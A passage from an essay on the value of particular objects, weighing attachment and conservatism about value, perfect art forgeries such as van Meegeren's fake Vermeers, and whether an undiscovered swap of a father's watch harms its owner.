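Particular value does little to justify the woman's preference for her father's watch. If the stranger plans to wear it, both watches will survive the swap. The argument about the statue would apply only if he meant to melt the watch down. A good painting finished this morning also has particular value, so this kind of value doesn't depend on an object's past. Personal value fits her case much better, because the stranger can't acquire her relation to the watch by buying it.

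### Three grounds for keeping a thing

Cohen's main view, which Nebel calls *existential conservatism*, is that we have reason to preserve an existing thing that has value beyond its usefulness, even when we could replace it with something as good or better. Nebel doubts that this is true of everything. A sandcastle may be valuable for its own sake, but nobody has reason to keep it forever. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but you should still give it up for a slightly better one.

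Another difficulty is that caring about particular things doesn't have to involve a bias toward existing ones. Quigley describes Samuel Scheffler's example of a painter, Jill, who cares about the new works she makes but has little interest in preserving art. O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), tries to isolate the bias by comparing a world in which a valuable thing has always existed and then vanishes with one in which the same thing appears and then lasts forever. People who share Cohen's attitude should prefer the second world. Quigley accepts that the case isolates the intuition, but he doubts that such an abstract preference can explain people's ordinary reluctance to trade things in.

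On Scheffler's own view, which Nebel calls *attitudinal conservatism*, the reason depends on people's attitudes. Valuing something means being attached to it and seeing yourself as having reason to preserve it. Attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can be attached to a replacement that doesn't exist yet. On this view, the woman has a reason to keep the watch, though her brother may not, and neither of them is mistaken.

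Nebel objects that we also have reason to preserve things that we don't value ourselves. His own examples are opera, Christianity and other people's children. A planet that nobody has ever seen might also be worth preserving, even though nobody is acquainted with it.

Nebel's alternative, *object-affecting conservatism*, holds that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes and that we should preserve them when that is good for them. Grinding up a sculpture is bad for the sculpture, but a sculpture that nobody ever makes is no worse off, so we don't have the same reason to create one. This explains the bias toward existing things better than Cohen's view does, provided that things can go well or badly for a sculpture. Nebel thinks they can but doesn't insist on it. Quigley points out that people who happily eat factory-farmed pigs are unlikely to care much about the good of paintings.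 Even if things can go badly for objects, it is hard to see how the swap would be bad for the father's watch if the stranger looks after it.

### Attachment and contentment

Quigley thinks attachment explains most of what needs explaining. People invest time and attention in the things around them, and it hurts to break the connection. He prefers the term "familiarity" to "acquaintance" because familiarity comes in degrees and can outlast the thing itself. A man can remain attached to his childhood home after it has been torn down. Someone who has spent years designing a dream house can even be attached to it though it has never existed, and Quigley thinks it would be better to build her that house than a slightly better one she has never imagined.

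Explaining why people become attached to things doesn't justify their attachments. Quigley's justification draws on Cohen's remarks about accepting the given. A person who is always ready to replace what he has will probably be less happy than one who is content with most of it, even if the replacements are improvements. So some tendency to become attached is good. People benefit most when they don't think about the benefit, since someone who calculates how much contentment he gains by keeping his old car is already comparing it with other cars.

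Quigley concludes that attachment doesn't conflict with maximizing value, because the pain of breaking an attachment and the good of being able to form attachments both count as values. This makes the woman's refusal reasonable, but it places the value mostly in her life and not in the watch. If a drug could painlessly remove her attachment, the pain of parting would no longer give her a reason to keep the watch. Her remaining reason would be the general benefits of being someone who forms attachments, and one exception might not reduce those benefits much.

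### Counting history as value

Sass describes what might be a simpler way for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, to accommodate Cohen's examples. If historical significance adds to a thing's final value, an old building may be better than the convenient office block that would replace it. A consequentialist would add up each building's final and instrumental value and keep the better one. On this account, Cohen is right to want to keep the old building but wrong to think that doing so sacrifices value.

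Sass presents this as a challenge but in the end sides with Cohen. He asks us to imagine a town that must choose between keeping its cathedral and building a theme park, and a similar town that has neither and can build only one. In the second town, planning delays mean that a new cathedral would have acquired the same historical significance by the time the theme park opened. It still seems reasonable to keep the cathedral in the first town and build the theme park in the second. In one of his numerical examples of how this could happen, the reason to preserve a thing has a strength of 98, the reason to create it only 90, and the reason to choose the alternative 95 in both cases. The cathedral's value is the same in both towns, so it can't explain the difference. Sass suggests that demolishing the cathedral would show disrespect for a heritage, while failing to build one wouldn't.

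He limits this to things that many people have reason to preserve, such as great paintings, memorials and old institutions, so the watch doesn't qualify. But the consequentialist can treat the watch in much the same way, by saying that it has more value for the daughter because her father wore it.

### A clock worth 10

The choice between these accounts affects what a person should do when he gets several offers in a row. Suppose a man owns a clock worth 10 units apart from any bias, and the bias counts as a weight of 3 against replacing it. Each replacement means scrapping the clock he has. Bader states the rule Cohen needs, that a replacement is justified only if the gain in value exceeds the weight. So the man refuses a clock worth 12, which would gain him only 2, but accepts one worth 14, which would gain him 4.

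Now suppose that every clock gets the same weight of 3 as soon as he owns it. He would trade the 10 directly for the 14, but he would not trade the 10 for the 12 or the 12 for the 14, because each of those trades gains him only 2. So if he can reach the 14 only by way of the 12, he keeps the 10, and if he ends up with the 12 by mistake, he keeps that. Two men with the same tastes could therefore end up with different clocks if they were offered the same ones in a different order.

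A standard way to show that someone's choices are irrational is to show that a trader could lead him through a series of trades back to what he started with, charging him at every step. Nobody can do that to this man, because he only accepts trades that raise the value of his clock by more than 3, so he can never trade his way back to the clock worth 10.

He can also deny that the two routes have the same result. Both end with the 14 on his wall, but the direct route destroys one clock and the indirect route destroys two. If each loss subtracts 3, the direct route comes to 14 − 3 = 11, which is better than keeping the 10, and the indirect route comes to 14 − 6 = 8, which is worse. Someone who cares what happens to the clocks has good reason to treat the routes differently.

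This defence could excuse too much. In *Status Quo Basing and the Logic of Value* (1999), Frederic Schick asks whether it is irrational to value things by how they depart from the status quo. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, reports Schick's idea that getting a mug when you have candy and already having a mug are different things to value. Nebel objects that almost any effect of how somebody presents a choice could be defended this way. We therefore need a separate reason to think the difference matters. In one of Nebel's examples, a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, with every sign changed and every driver's memories adjusted. Many people would say that Britain has no reason to refuse just because it drives on the left now. The clocks differ from this case only if scrapping one destroys something worth keeping.

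Bader raises a harder problem for Cohen. If the old clock gets extra weight because it exists, the replacement will get the same weight once it exists. If the weight counts for both clocks, the man gives up 13 and gets 15, so he should accept the clock worth 12 after all, and the bias makes no difference. Cohen could reply that the weight doesn't count when a thing exists only because of the choice being made. But then the man should regret the swap beforehand and be glad of it afterwards, when the new clock exists and its weight counts.

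The problem is worst when the man could get the old clock back. Quigley imagines a button that restores something exactly but removes whatever replaced it. Suppose the man has such a button. His grandmother left him the clock worth 10, and someone has replaced it with the clock worth 12. If existing gives a thing extra weight, the new clock now counts as 15 and the lost one as 10, so he shouldn't press the button. According to Quigley, Cohen accepted this implication of his view and regarded it as a shortcoming. The other accounts have different implications, assuming that the man's attachment to the old clock has faded after some years and he has become attached to the new one.

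| Source of the weight of 3 | Holding the 12, offered the 14 | Holding the 12, able to restore the old clock |
|---|---|---|
| The clock exists | Refuse (14 against 15) | Refuse (10 against 15) |
| Its history in his family | Accept (14 against 12) | Restore (13 against 12) |
| His attachment, after a week | Accept (14 against 12) | Restore (13 against 12) |
| His attachment, after many years | Refuse (14 against 15) | Refuse (10 against 15) |

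If the weight comes from history, the man's choices depend very little on the order of the offers, because a new clock has no family history to give him a reason to keep it. If it comes from attachment, the order matters more as time passes, but this doesn't seem irrational. People who have settled in a town often wouldn't leave it for one they would have preferred at the start. Nebel similarly doubts that his love of philosophy should be irrelevant to whether he would be better off as a great basketball player.

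A preference for an object is suspect if it appears as soon as someone owns the object. If a man is already reluctant to give up a clock that arrived this morning, neither history nor attachment could explain why. He is probably showing an endowment effect, and he should distrust the same reluctance when it concerns his grandmother's clock.

The exact size of the weight does not matter much. Quigley suggests modelling the bias as a multiplier, so that a familiar thing counts as, say, 1.2 times its value. The 10 then counts as 12 and the 12 as 14.4, and the man still refuses both small steps and accepts the large one.

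A more important question is whether there is a matching bias against bad things. Bader points out that if we should love what is good, symmetry suggests that we should be especially keen to get rid of what is bad. Suppose a clock is so ugly that it is worth −10, and that its existence counts a further 3 against it. Its total is −13, so its owner should replace it with one worth −12. He should then replace that one with one worth −14, and so on, with each clock worse than the last. Cohen needs a reason to apply the bias only to good things. Those who appeal to attachment have one, because attachment can make people keep bad things but doesn't make them eager to get worse ones instead.

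Critics also object that the losses add up over many replacements. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, describes an immortal person who is replaced every hundred years by someone slightly happier. If each replacement makes things worse for as long as the original would have lasted, the world keeps getting worse while its inhabitants approach utopia. Similarly, in the clock example, forty-five replacements that each add 2 would take the man from 10 to 100, but the losses would add up to 135. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the losses count forever, but less of one for Quigley, since on his account attachments to lost things usually fade.

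The post also considers a one-off penalty for replacement. If replacing a child costs 1,000 units and the new child would be 1,500 units happier, this view would imply that parents ought to accept the exchange. A reader replies that moderate conservatives need only rule out replacement for marginal gains. That reply is reasonable for clocks, but most parents would find it shocking as an explanation of why they keep their children.

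### Whether love includes refusing to swap

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat a parent's refusal to replace a child as a matter of weighing values. They hold that loving someone involves not regarding them as replaceable, so a mother looking for a better daughter wouldn't love the one she had. Nebel gives the example of Job, who has ten more children after his first ones die. Job could reasonably love the new children without thinking they made up for the loss.

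Niko Kolodny explains a mother's refusal to swap her daughter for a perfect duplicate by saying that love is a way of valuing a relationship. The mother's relationship with her daughter ultimately justifies her love. If the daughter's jokes and temper justified it, the duplicate would have an equal claim to it, but the mother has no relationship with the duplicate. Grau's account of unique value and Scheffler's account of attachment support the same conclusion. If they are right, a critic can't remove the refusal to swap as a bias without also damaging the love.

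The woman can say something similar about the watch. She values it as part of her relationship with her father, and the duplicate was never part of that. The comparison is imperfect, because a watch can't love her back and she would part with it for a little over $400. But the watch matters to her because of a relationship with a person.

*Against Conservatism About Value* quotes Chappell as calling Cohen's argument the best objection to utilitarianism he has encountered, but Chappell rejects its first step, that valuable things are worth cherishing in Cohen's sense. He agrees that it is good to love particular people and things, but he compares this to having a false belief that makes you happy. On his view, the benefits of attachment are reasons to be attached rather than evidence that the object deserves it. Nebel relies on the same distinction elsewhere. A short child may be better off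 if he stops wanting to be the world's best basketball player, but it doesn't follow that another life would be better for him.

Chappell's comparison would be apt if the woman's attachment included a false belief, but it need not include one. Chappell has to say that the woman's father having worn one watch gives her no reason to cherish it more than the other, presumably because that fact isn't about what the watch is like in itself. This is close to Moore's assumption, which the examples of Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress give us some reason to reject. Chappell could reject those examples too, and explain our reactions to them as further attachments that we are lucky to have.

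Quigley thinks that the appeal to the nature of love or valuing, even if correct, doesn't show that anyone ought to value the watch in the first place. If valuing a thing always involves wanting to keep it, then anyone who values the watch will resist the swap. The woman can therefore defend her refusal as part of being attached to her father's watch, but that defence doesn't show that her brother should be attached to it too.

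## What, if anything, is wrong with a perfect forgery?

In 1937 the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, a newly discovered painting that a leading authority on Dutch art called "every inch a Vermeer". Han van Meegeren, a living Dutch painter, had made it. According to the philosopher Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes*, critics had dismissed van Meegeren's own work, and he planned to let them praise a fake Vermeer before revealing who had painted it. They would then have to admit either that they could be wrong or that he was as good as Vermeer. He used badger-hair brushes, ground his own lapis lazuli, collected old canvases and worked out how to make paint crack as if it were centuries old. But the first forgery earned him so much that he kept quiet and made more.

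Han van Meegeren confessed only because one of his fake Vermeers had reached the collection of Nazi leader Hermann Göring. After the war, investigators arrested him for his part in the sale. According to the New Statesman (2021), he spent six weeks in jail before saying he had painted it himself, along with five other Vermeers. Nobody believed him, so the investigators had him paint another to demonstrate his methods. Prosecutors then dropped the collaboration charge and tried him for forgery instead. He was sentenced to one year and died in December 1947.

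The paint on *Emmaus* was the same before and after van Meegeren's confession. If the painting deserved praise in 1937, it is hard to see why it stopped deserving it, and if it didn't, the critics had admired it because of Vermeer's name. This puzzle differs slightly from the one about the watch, because van Meegeren didn't copy an existing Vermeer. But several philosophers have extended their explanations of what is wrong with his paintings to perfect copies.

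### Snobs and confused people

The writer Arthur Koestler thought a work's origin has nothing to do with its beauty. The blog Art and Culture Zone (2017) quotes him on some paintings of saints in Lübeck, which lost their value when people found out a man named Malskat had painted them. Koestler asks whether the saints are any less beautiful for that. He also discusses a buyer who pays a huge sum for an original, perhaps a Picasso pen drawing, but has no interest in a reproduction he couldn't tell from it. In Dutton's summary, Koestler considers this buyer confused at best and a snob at worst.

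Snobbery and confusion are different failings. A snob wants the drawing for what other people will think of him, and he may get what he wants. The confused buyer believes he is enjoying the lines when he is enjoying the artist's name. Only the confused buyer has a bias in the narrow sense, since he would have reason to reject the name's influence if he noticed it. This confusion is probably common. In *What's wrong with an art fake?*, Wolz and Carbon found that people rated the quality of identical pictures lower when the label said "copy".

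Alfred Lessing agreed in 1965 that being a forgery makes no difference to a painting's aesthetic value, but he thought that forgeries lack originality. *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding* (Irvin, 2007) explains that he judged originality by what an artist or school added to the art of their time. Vermeer's way of painting was new in the seventeenth century, but van Meegeren's twentieth-century imitation of it added nothing. Lessing also said that forgeries lack artistic integrity, because their style doesn't belong to the period they were made in.

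Irvin has good counterexamples to the claim about integrity. If Georges Braque had passed off his own Cubist paintings as Picassos, they would have been forgeries in what was then a current style. And the artists Komar and Melamid openly use past styles without forging anything. Her examples don't affect the claim about originality, but that claim gives little reason to prefer an original to its perfect duplicate. Lessing says originality belongs to the whole output of an artist or school, not to a particular work. If so, no single Vermeer has it, and a copy of one can hardly be worse for lacking it.

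### Goodman's two pictures

In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman imagines a viewer looking at an original picture and a forgery of it. Laboratory tests have shown which is which, but she can't tell them apart by looking. Goodman asks whether there can be an aesthetic difference between them for her, now. Allesøe (2018), in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*, explains that "looking" here means looking without special instruments, and that how much a person sees this way depends partly on training.

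Goodman argues that there is a difference between the original and the forgery. Knowing that one picture is a forgery gives the viewer evidence that there may be a difference she can learn to see, so her present looking becomes practice in seeing it. She should therefore look at the pictures differently from now on, comparing particular details and calling other works to mind. So her experience of the two pictures can change before she can tell them apart.

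A teacher who has just learned that a boy in her class has an identical twin is in a similar position. She can't yet tell the brothers apart, but she starts looking for a difference, such as a mole or a way of standing.

The van Meegeren case supports Goodman's argument. Experts first had to judge one unfamiliar picture by comparing it with the Vermeers they knew. Once they accepted it, they compared the next forgery with a group that included the first, so each mistake made another one easier. After van Meegeren confessed, they could remove the forgeries from the group and compare them with one another, and now an informed layman can easily tell a van Meegeren from a Vermeer. Dutton agrees with Goodman here and adds that some of the later forgeries were so bad that one wonders how they fooled anybody.

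Irvin points out that Goodman explicitly denies arguing that the forgery is worse, and that on his view a known forgery can sharpen a person's eye. Allesøe repeats an objection by H. Steele, who asks why we should call the difference Goodman describes aesthetic, since sorting pictures by author sounds like work for an archivist. Goodman can fairly answer that the viewer comes to see the pictures differently, and doesn't just file them differently.

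But suppose the second picture is a perfect duplicate and the viewer knows it. Nobody will ever learn to see a difference, so the test result isn't evidence that she might. Looking harder no longer trains her to tell the pictures apart, and she has no reason to compare details that are certain to match.

Goodman replies that this case doesn't help an opponent who says that aesthetic differences must be visible. Nobody can see that two pictures will *always* look alike, so the opponent would need some other kind of proof. But Robert Hopkins, in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, shows that a more careful opponent can avoid this objection. She can say that two pictures differ aesthetically only if somebody could eventually learn to tell them apart, without claiming that looking alone will settle whether anybody could. This view is close to Goodman's own reasoning about ordinary forgeries,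 and it implies that perfect duplicates don't differ aesthetically.

Goodman gives us an excellent reason to keep track of which picture is the original whenever a copy might be imperfect, as real copies always might be. But he gives us no reason to prefer the original if we are sure the copy is exact.

### Seeing a picture as what it is

Hopkins thinks perfect duplicates can still differ aesthetically. His argument begins with an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which have the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but stick out from the wall like relief maps. People there would see Picasso's painting as an unusually flat guernica. It looks violent and dynamic to us, but it might look cold and lifeless to them, even though their eyes work just as ours do.

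If one object can look different to people who think of it differently, two matching objects can too. A viewer might see one picture as ground-breaking and the other as a copy, even though she wouldn't notice if somebody secretly swapped them. Hopkins recognises that this isn't enough to establish an aesthetic difference. A comedian can get us to hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria, but we learn nothing about the aria from that. Hopkins answers that the right way to see a picture is the way that matches the facts. If one picture was ground-breaking and its duplicate wasn't, seeing the duplicate as ground-breaking is a mistake, even if nobody can detect the mistake by looking.

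Knowledge doesn't change every experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal even when we are sure they are equal. Hopkins therefore doesn't claim to prove that people can see originality in a picture rather than merely know about it, but he thinks that those who deny it should have to say why.

Another objection is that a viewer could have exactly the same experience in front of either picture, so she has no reason to choose the original. Hopkins replies that her experience is accurate only in front of the original, and that this may be reason enough. He admits that the reply depends on the much larger question of whether accuracy matters to us apart from how things seem.

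Hopkins's argument also gives less reason to prefer the original when the viewer knows that the duplicate is a copy. She can still accurately think, "Nobody had composed a picture like this before Vermeer did," and see the composition as ground-breaking, which it was. But she can't accurately think, "Vermeer put this paint here." Whether Hopkins has found an advantage for the original therefore depends on which thought matters to her experience. If originality belongs to the composition, she can appreciate it in the copy too.

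### A speeded-up piano

Dutton thinks Koestler and Lessing have misunderstood what people admire in a work of art. He imagines Smith listening to a new recording of difficult piano studies by Franz Liszt and marvelling at the pianist's speed and accuracy. Jones then tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith's enthusiasm disappears, though the sounds are the same.

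Smith isn't a snob, because he was admiring something he thought a person had done with ten fingers, and nobody had done it. Dutton argues that all art is to some degree a performance. A painting is the end product of one, in which an artist solved problems within certain limits. For example, fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin a reddish robe and a blue cloak, which are hard colours to combine. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, and Filippino Lippi used it to cover the robe completely. Somebody who sees only a pleasant arrangement of colours misses how the painters solved this problem.

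In Dutton's view, forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. That can happen even if nobody lies about who made the work, as when a pianist announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed earlier. Van Meegeren's real achievement was to imitate seventeenth-century painting in the twentieth century. Dutton thinks this was far from negligible, but it was not the same kind of achievement as Vermeer's. So the critics who changed their minds about *Emmaus* had a good reason, because they had learned that the achievement they were praising had never taken place.

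Irvin worries that Dutton makes achievement too important. She imagines a painter who is losing her sight and has to work through a small magnifying glass, relying on memory for the rest of the canvas. Two areas of the finished picture don't match in style. We may admire the painter more when we learn why, but the mismatch is still a flaw in the picture. That seems right, and it means that achievement isn't the only thing that matters about a painting. But Koestler needs the stronger claim that achievement doesn't matter, and Irvin's example doesn't show that.

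None of this counts against an honest duplicate. A museum that labels a picture "exact copy of a Vermeer, made by machine last year" hasn't misrepresented anybody's achievement. Dutton's own example suggests that an original has no special importance. Smith was listening to a recording, and presumably other people owned identical ones. If the pianist really had played that fast, any copy would have let a listener admire the playing, and hardly anybody would insist on hearing the master tape.

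### What an undetected forgery teaches

Irvin argues that forgery does more harm than we notice if we look only at the forged painting. People learn to judge art partly on trust. A visitor who loves the light in Vermeer's paintings but doesn't see the point of some other feature may reasonably assume that Vermeer knew what he was doing, and keep looking until she sees the point. If the feature is the work of the forger van Meegeren, her trust misleads her about how to judge art.

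This probably happened with *Emmaus*. Irvin says that its figures' deep-set, hollow eyes look more like photographs of 1930s celebrities than like Vermeer's portraits. Critics of the 1930s liked that look, which helped convince them that the painting was a superb Vermeer. In turn, Vermeer's name would have made the look seem more distinguished. Van Meegeren also forged Frans Hals and Pieter de Hooch, so all three painters would have seemed to share features that were really his. Taking the forgeries down doesn't immediately correct such mistakes, because people may not know which of their opinions came from the forgeries. Irvin recommends studying exposed forgeries next to genuine works, much as a scientist uses a control group.

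If Irvin is right about why forgery is harmful, a secret but perfect copy of an existing Vermeer would do very little harm. Everything visible in it comes from Vermeer, so visitors who trust it will learn the right lessons about his style. At worst, if both pictures came to light, historians might conclude that he had painted the same scene twice. Irvin warns that we can't be sure a copy is perfect just because nobody has found a difference yet. But this is again a reason to doubt real copies, not the imaginary one, which is exact by definition.

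### Another instance of the same painting

The philosopher Gregory Currie goes further and denies that the original canvas has any special status as art. As Irvin reports his view, a copy that nobody could distinguish from the original may be another instance of the same work, much as two printed copies of a novel are instances of one book. The copy gives viewers the same experience and basis for judging the artist's achievement.

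Nelson Goodman called painting an "autographic" art, which means that even the most exact duplicate of a work doesn't count as genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) contrasts painting with music, where an orchestra playing from a modern printed score is still performing Beethoven's Fifth. Etching is also autographic, and although a Rembrandt etching can have many originals, they must all come from the plate he used.

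But Goodman's distinction follows the way people already treat different arts. He thought that music was autographic until musicians developed a notation, and he described architecture as being in transition. So the distinction reflects people's refusal to accept copies of paintings as genuine, but it can't justify that refusal. The people who denied that a remade *Dawn* was the same painting were following the same custom. If a machine could copy paintings perfectly, the custom might change.

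Currie's view needs one restriction. Hopkins mentions duplicates produced by random natural events. If wind and spilled paint happened to produce an exact match for a Vermeer, we couldn't learn what Vermeer did by looking at it. An ordinary copy does let us learn this, because its appearance depends on how Vermeer painted. So even somebody who cares only about achievement has to care about a picture's history. That history must lead back to Vermeer, but it can pass through a machine.

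### The achievement, the canvas and the experience

Someone who says she loves a Vermeer might value what Vermeer did, the canvas he did it on, or the experience of looking at it. She usually does not need to say which, because the original gives her all three. A perfect duplicate, openly presented as one, separates them because it looks the same but is not the canvas Vermeer painted.

Vermeer's achievement happened in the seventeenth century. Nobody can add to it or take it away by altering the canvas now, and a perfect copy records it as fully as the canvas does. The copy can also give a viewer every visual pleasure that the original can, except whatever she gets from knowing that Vermeer applied this paint.

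A perfect duplicate of a Vermeer would be as good as the original as evidence of what Vermeer did. Scientists have confirmed van Meegeren's confession by measuring lead and radium in his paint, but a perfect duplicate would match the original in both, so the same test would wrongly date it to Vermeer's lifetime. It would also contain any clue that historians might find in the original. There is still a strong practical reason to keep originals, because actual copies are imperfect and historians may one day learn something from a real Vermeer that nobody has thought to look for.

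The remaining reason to prefer the original is that Vermeer painted it. The woman has the same kind of reason for keeping her father's watch, and it may be a good one if an object's history can give it final value. But it doesn't make the original a better painting. A collector can want the canvas Vermeer worked on without being confused, but one who thinks it has a finer composition than its exact duplicate is wrong, and Koestler is right to call him confused if he pays more for that reason.

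Collectors could find out whether they care about the composition, the canvas itself, or both by imagining that sunlight had bleached the original blank after somebody made a perfect copy. Those who love the composition would go to see the copy. Anyone who would still make a special journey to see the blank canvas must care about the canvas itself. Many people would probably want to see both, and might spend longer in front of the copy.

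These motives can be hard to tell apart, because the value of the canvas depends on the achievement. Lincoln's famous pen matters more than one he used for a grocery bill, though both would be his. People probably also care more about owning the canvas of a masterpiece than that of a minor work by the same painter. So a collector who pays the largest premiums for the originals of the best paintings may seem to think the copies are worse art, even if he knows they are just as good to look at.

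## Is a person harmed by a swap they never discover?

A thief breaks into the woman's house, takes the watch her father wore and leaves a perfect duplicate in its place. For thirty years she thinks of her father whenever she winds the duplicate, and she dies without anyone having noticed the swap.

When the stranger offered her money for the watch, she knew that accepting would leave her with the duplicate. Somebody who thinks that only feelings matter could say she refused because looking at the duplicate would have made her sad. That explanation doesn't work for the theft, because she never discovers the swap and feels exactly what she would have felt anyway. If the thief still harmed her, having the original was good for her in a way that doesn't depend on how it felt.

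### What each theory of well-being implies

Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person living it. Hedonists think well-being consists entirely in the balance of pleasure over pain, so on their view the thief did not harm the woman. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (Bramble 2016) bases hedonism on the *experience requirement*, the principle that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how her experiences feel.

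A hedonist who dislikes this result could claim that the swap did change her experience. Some philosophers hold that what a mental state is about depends partly on facts outside the head. On that view, wearing her father's watch and only seeming to wear it would be different experiences, even though she can't tell them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a good reply. If facts she can't detect can change what her experience is, they might just as well change how good her life is.

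Desire theorists think that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that they mean the fulfilment of the desire, not the feeling of satisfaction. The woman wanted her father's watch and for thirty years didn't have it, so on this view the thief harmed her. Her brother, who would happily take the duplicate, would have lost little by the same theft. If all she wants is something that reminds her of her father, the duplicate fulfils that desire. Some desire theorists also count only the desires that a fully informed person would have, which might exclude hers if it rested on a belief that something of him was in the watch.

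Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If knowledge is on the list, the woman loses a little of it, because she is now wrong about where her watch came from. The blog Hands and Cities suggests asking how wrong people in a simulated world are about the real one, and by that test she is wrong on only one point. A list might also include a real connection with the people we love, but the theft doesn't change the fact that her father loved her. To find a serious harm, a list theorist has to think that having the watch he wore is part of that connection and not merely a token of it.

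Hybrid theorists, who combine these ideas, can disagree about the watch. Many hold that something on the list benefits a person only if she enjoys it or wants it. The woman enjoyed having her father's watch before the theft, and afterwards she still had the enjoyment but no longer had the watch. If having it was good for her, she lost that good, however pleasant the thirty years were. Others might add that a loss harms her only if it affects her experience, in which case the thief did her no harm.

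### Larger deceptions

Philosophers who think that the thief did harm her can appeal to bigger deceptions. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Inside, you wouldn't know that the experiences weren't real. If how a life feels is all that matters to how well it goes, you should plug in, but Nozick expected most people to refuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* argues that their refusal can't prove that reality is good for us, since many people could care about something that isn't good for them. At most, the best explanation of their refusal is that reality is good for us.

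In his essay "Death", Thomas Nagel considers a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back without his ever knowing. A hedonist would say that the man is harmed only if he finds out. Nagel thinks that being betrayed is already bad, and that this is why discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy. If the woman found out about the theft, she too would be upset about something that had already happened. The hedonist can answer that people get more pleasure from life if they care about things other than pleasure, so they are naturally upset to lose those things. That would explain her distress without making the theft itself a harm.

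Shelly Kagan compares two businessmen who are equally happy. One has the love of his family and the respect of his colleagues, and the other only thinks he does, because everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people think the deceived man's life is worse. In *How To Use the Experience Machine*, Lin (2016) recommends comparing lives that feel identical, as Kagan does, instead of asking people whether they would plug into the machine. The woman's thirty years with the duplicate feel the same to her as thirty years with the original would have, so the two can be compared in this way.

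But the businessman has lost nearly everything he cares about, while the woman has lost a watch, so someone can be sure that his life is worse and quite unsure about hers. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that people who compare lives like these are judging morality rather than well-being, since a life lived in reality does more for the world. That suspicion matters less for the watch, because the woman does the same amount of good whichever one she wears.

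### Which desires count, and when

A desire theorist who counts every desire must accept some implausible harms and benefits. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger and strongly wanting her life to go well. They never meet again, he forgets about her, and years later her life does go well. It is hard to believe that this improves his life. Similarly, a woman may want the *Mona Lisa* in the Louvre to be the one Leonardo painted. If someone secretly replaced it, few people would say that her life had got worse.

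James Griffin discussed the experience requirement as a way to exclude such cases, since neither the stranger's success nor the fake *Mona Lisa* ever enters the person's experience. He thought it excluded too much, because a father who wants his children to be happy doesn't get what he wants if somebody deceives him into thinking they are. In a summary on Philosophy, et cetera, Lin says the existing arguments for the requirement fail. He thinks the most promising one is that the requirement would explain why only beings with feelings can be well or badly off. But a theorist could explain that in other ways, for instance by holding that well-being consists in getting what one wants, since objects such as watches don't want anything.

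As a remedy, Parfit considered counting only desires about one's own life. The woman's desire to have the watch her father wore passes this test, because it is a desire about what she herself has. The test is harder to apply if she has given the watch to a nephew in Australia and the thief swaps it there. She still wants him to have the real one, but it isn't clear whether that is a desire about her life or about his.

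It is also hard to say when the thief harmed her. Being asleep at the time doesn't matter, since people don't stop wanting things when they sleep. A desire theorist might say that the harm lasted as long as she wanted the watch and didn't have it, so if the thief had returned it after a month, he would have harmed her for a month. But it is odd to say that she was worse off on a particular day twelve years later, when she was cheerful and busy. Some philosophers assess well-being only over a whole life, while others also assess it at particular times. On the whole-life view, the theft might have made her life worse without making any single day worse. That seems the better answer for a desire as long-lasting as hers, but it assumes that a loss she never felt can harm her.

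### Testing the experience machine

The case for unfelt harm relies heavily on people's reactions to imaginary deceptions, and experiments give reasons to distrust those reactions. In Weijers (2013), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 66 of 79 students given Nozick's scenario chose reality over the machine, but a third of them seemed to reject the terms of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Philosophers did no better in Löhr (2018), *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, where 46% of those who chose reality had misread or resisted the story, compared with 39% of non-philosophers.

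Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine story in 2010. McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes his vignette, in which the operators apologise for connecting you to the machine some time ago in place of somebody else. You can return to your real life, or stay and have your memory of the conversation erased. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of 24 students chose it. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did. When students were told only that life outside was "not at all like" the one they knew, 59% stayed in the machine.

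If people valued reality very highly, more of them should have left the machine. De Brigard attributes their choices to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this explanation. However, his scenarios reverse the bias rather than remove it, since people would now have to give up the machine.

Weijers tried to avoid status quo bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he has to choose one or the other for the rest of his life. About 55% of participants said the machine would be best for him, whereas 16% had accepted Nozick's offer of life in the machine for themselves. But *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes only 12 points of this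 roughly 40-point gap to neutralising the status quo, another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to cutting other distractions out of the story.

Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that someone could prefer the machine for him and still think reality is good for him, if they think pleasure matters more. De Brigard's results fit that view, because many more people chose reality when it was pleasant. So Rowland rewrote the story to make Boris's two possible lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people then chose the real one.

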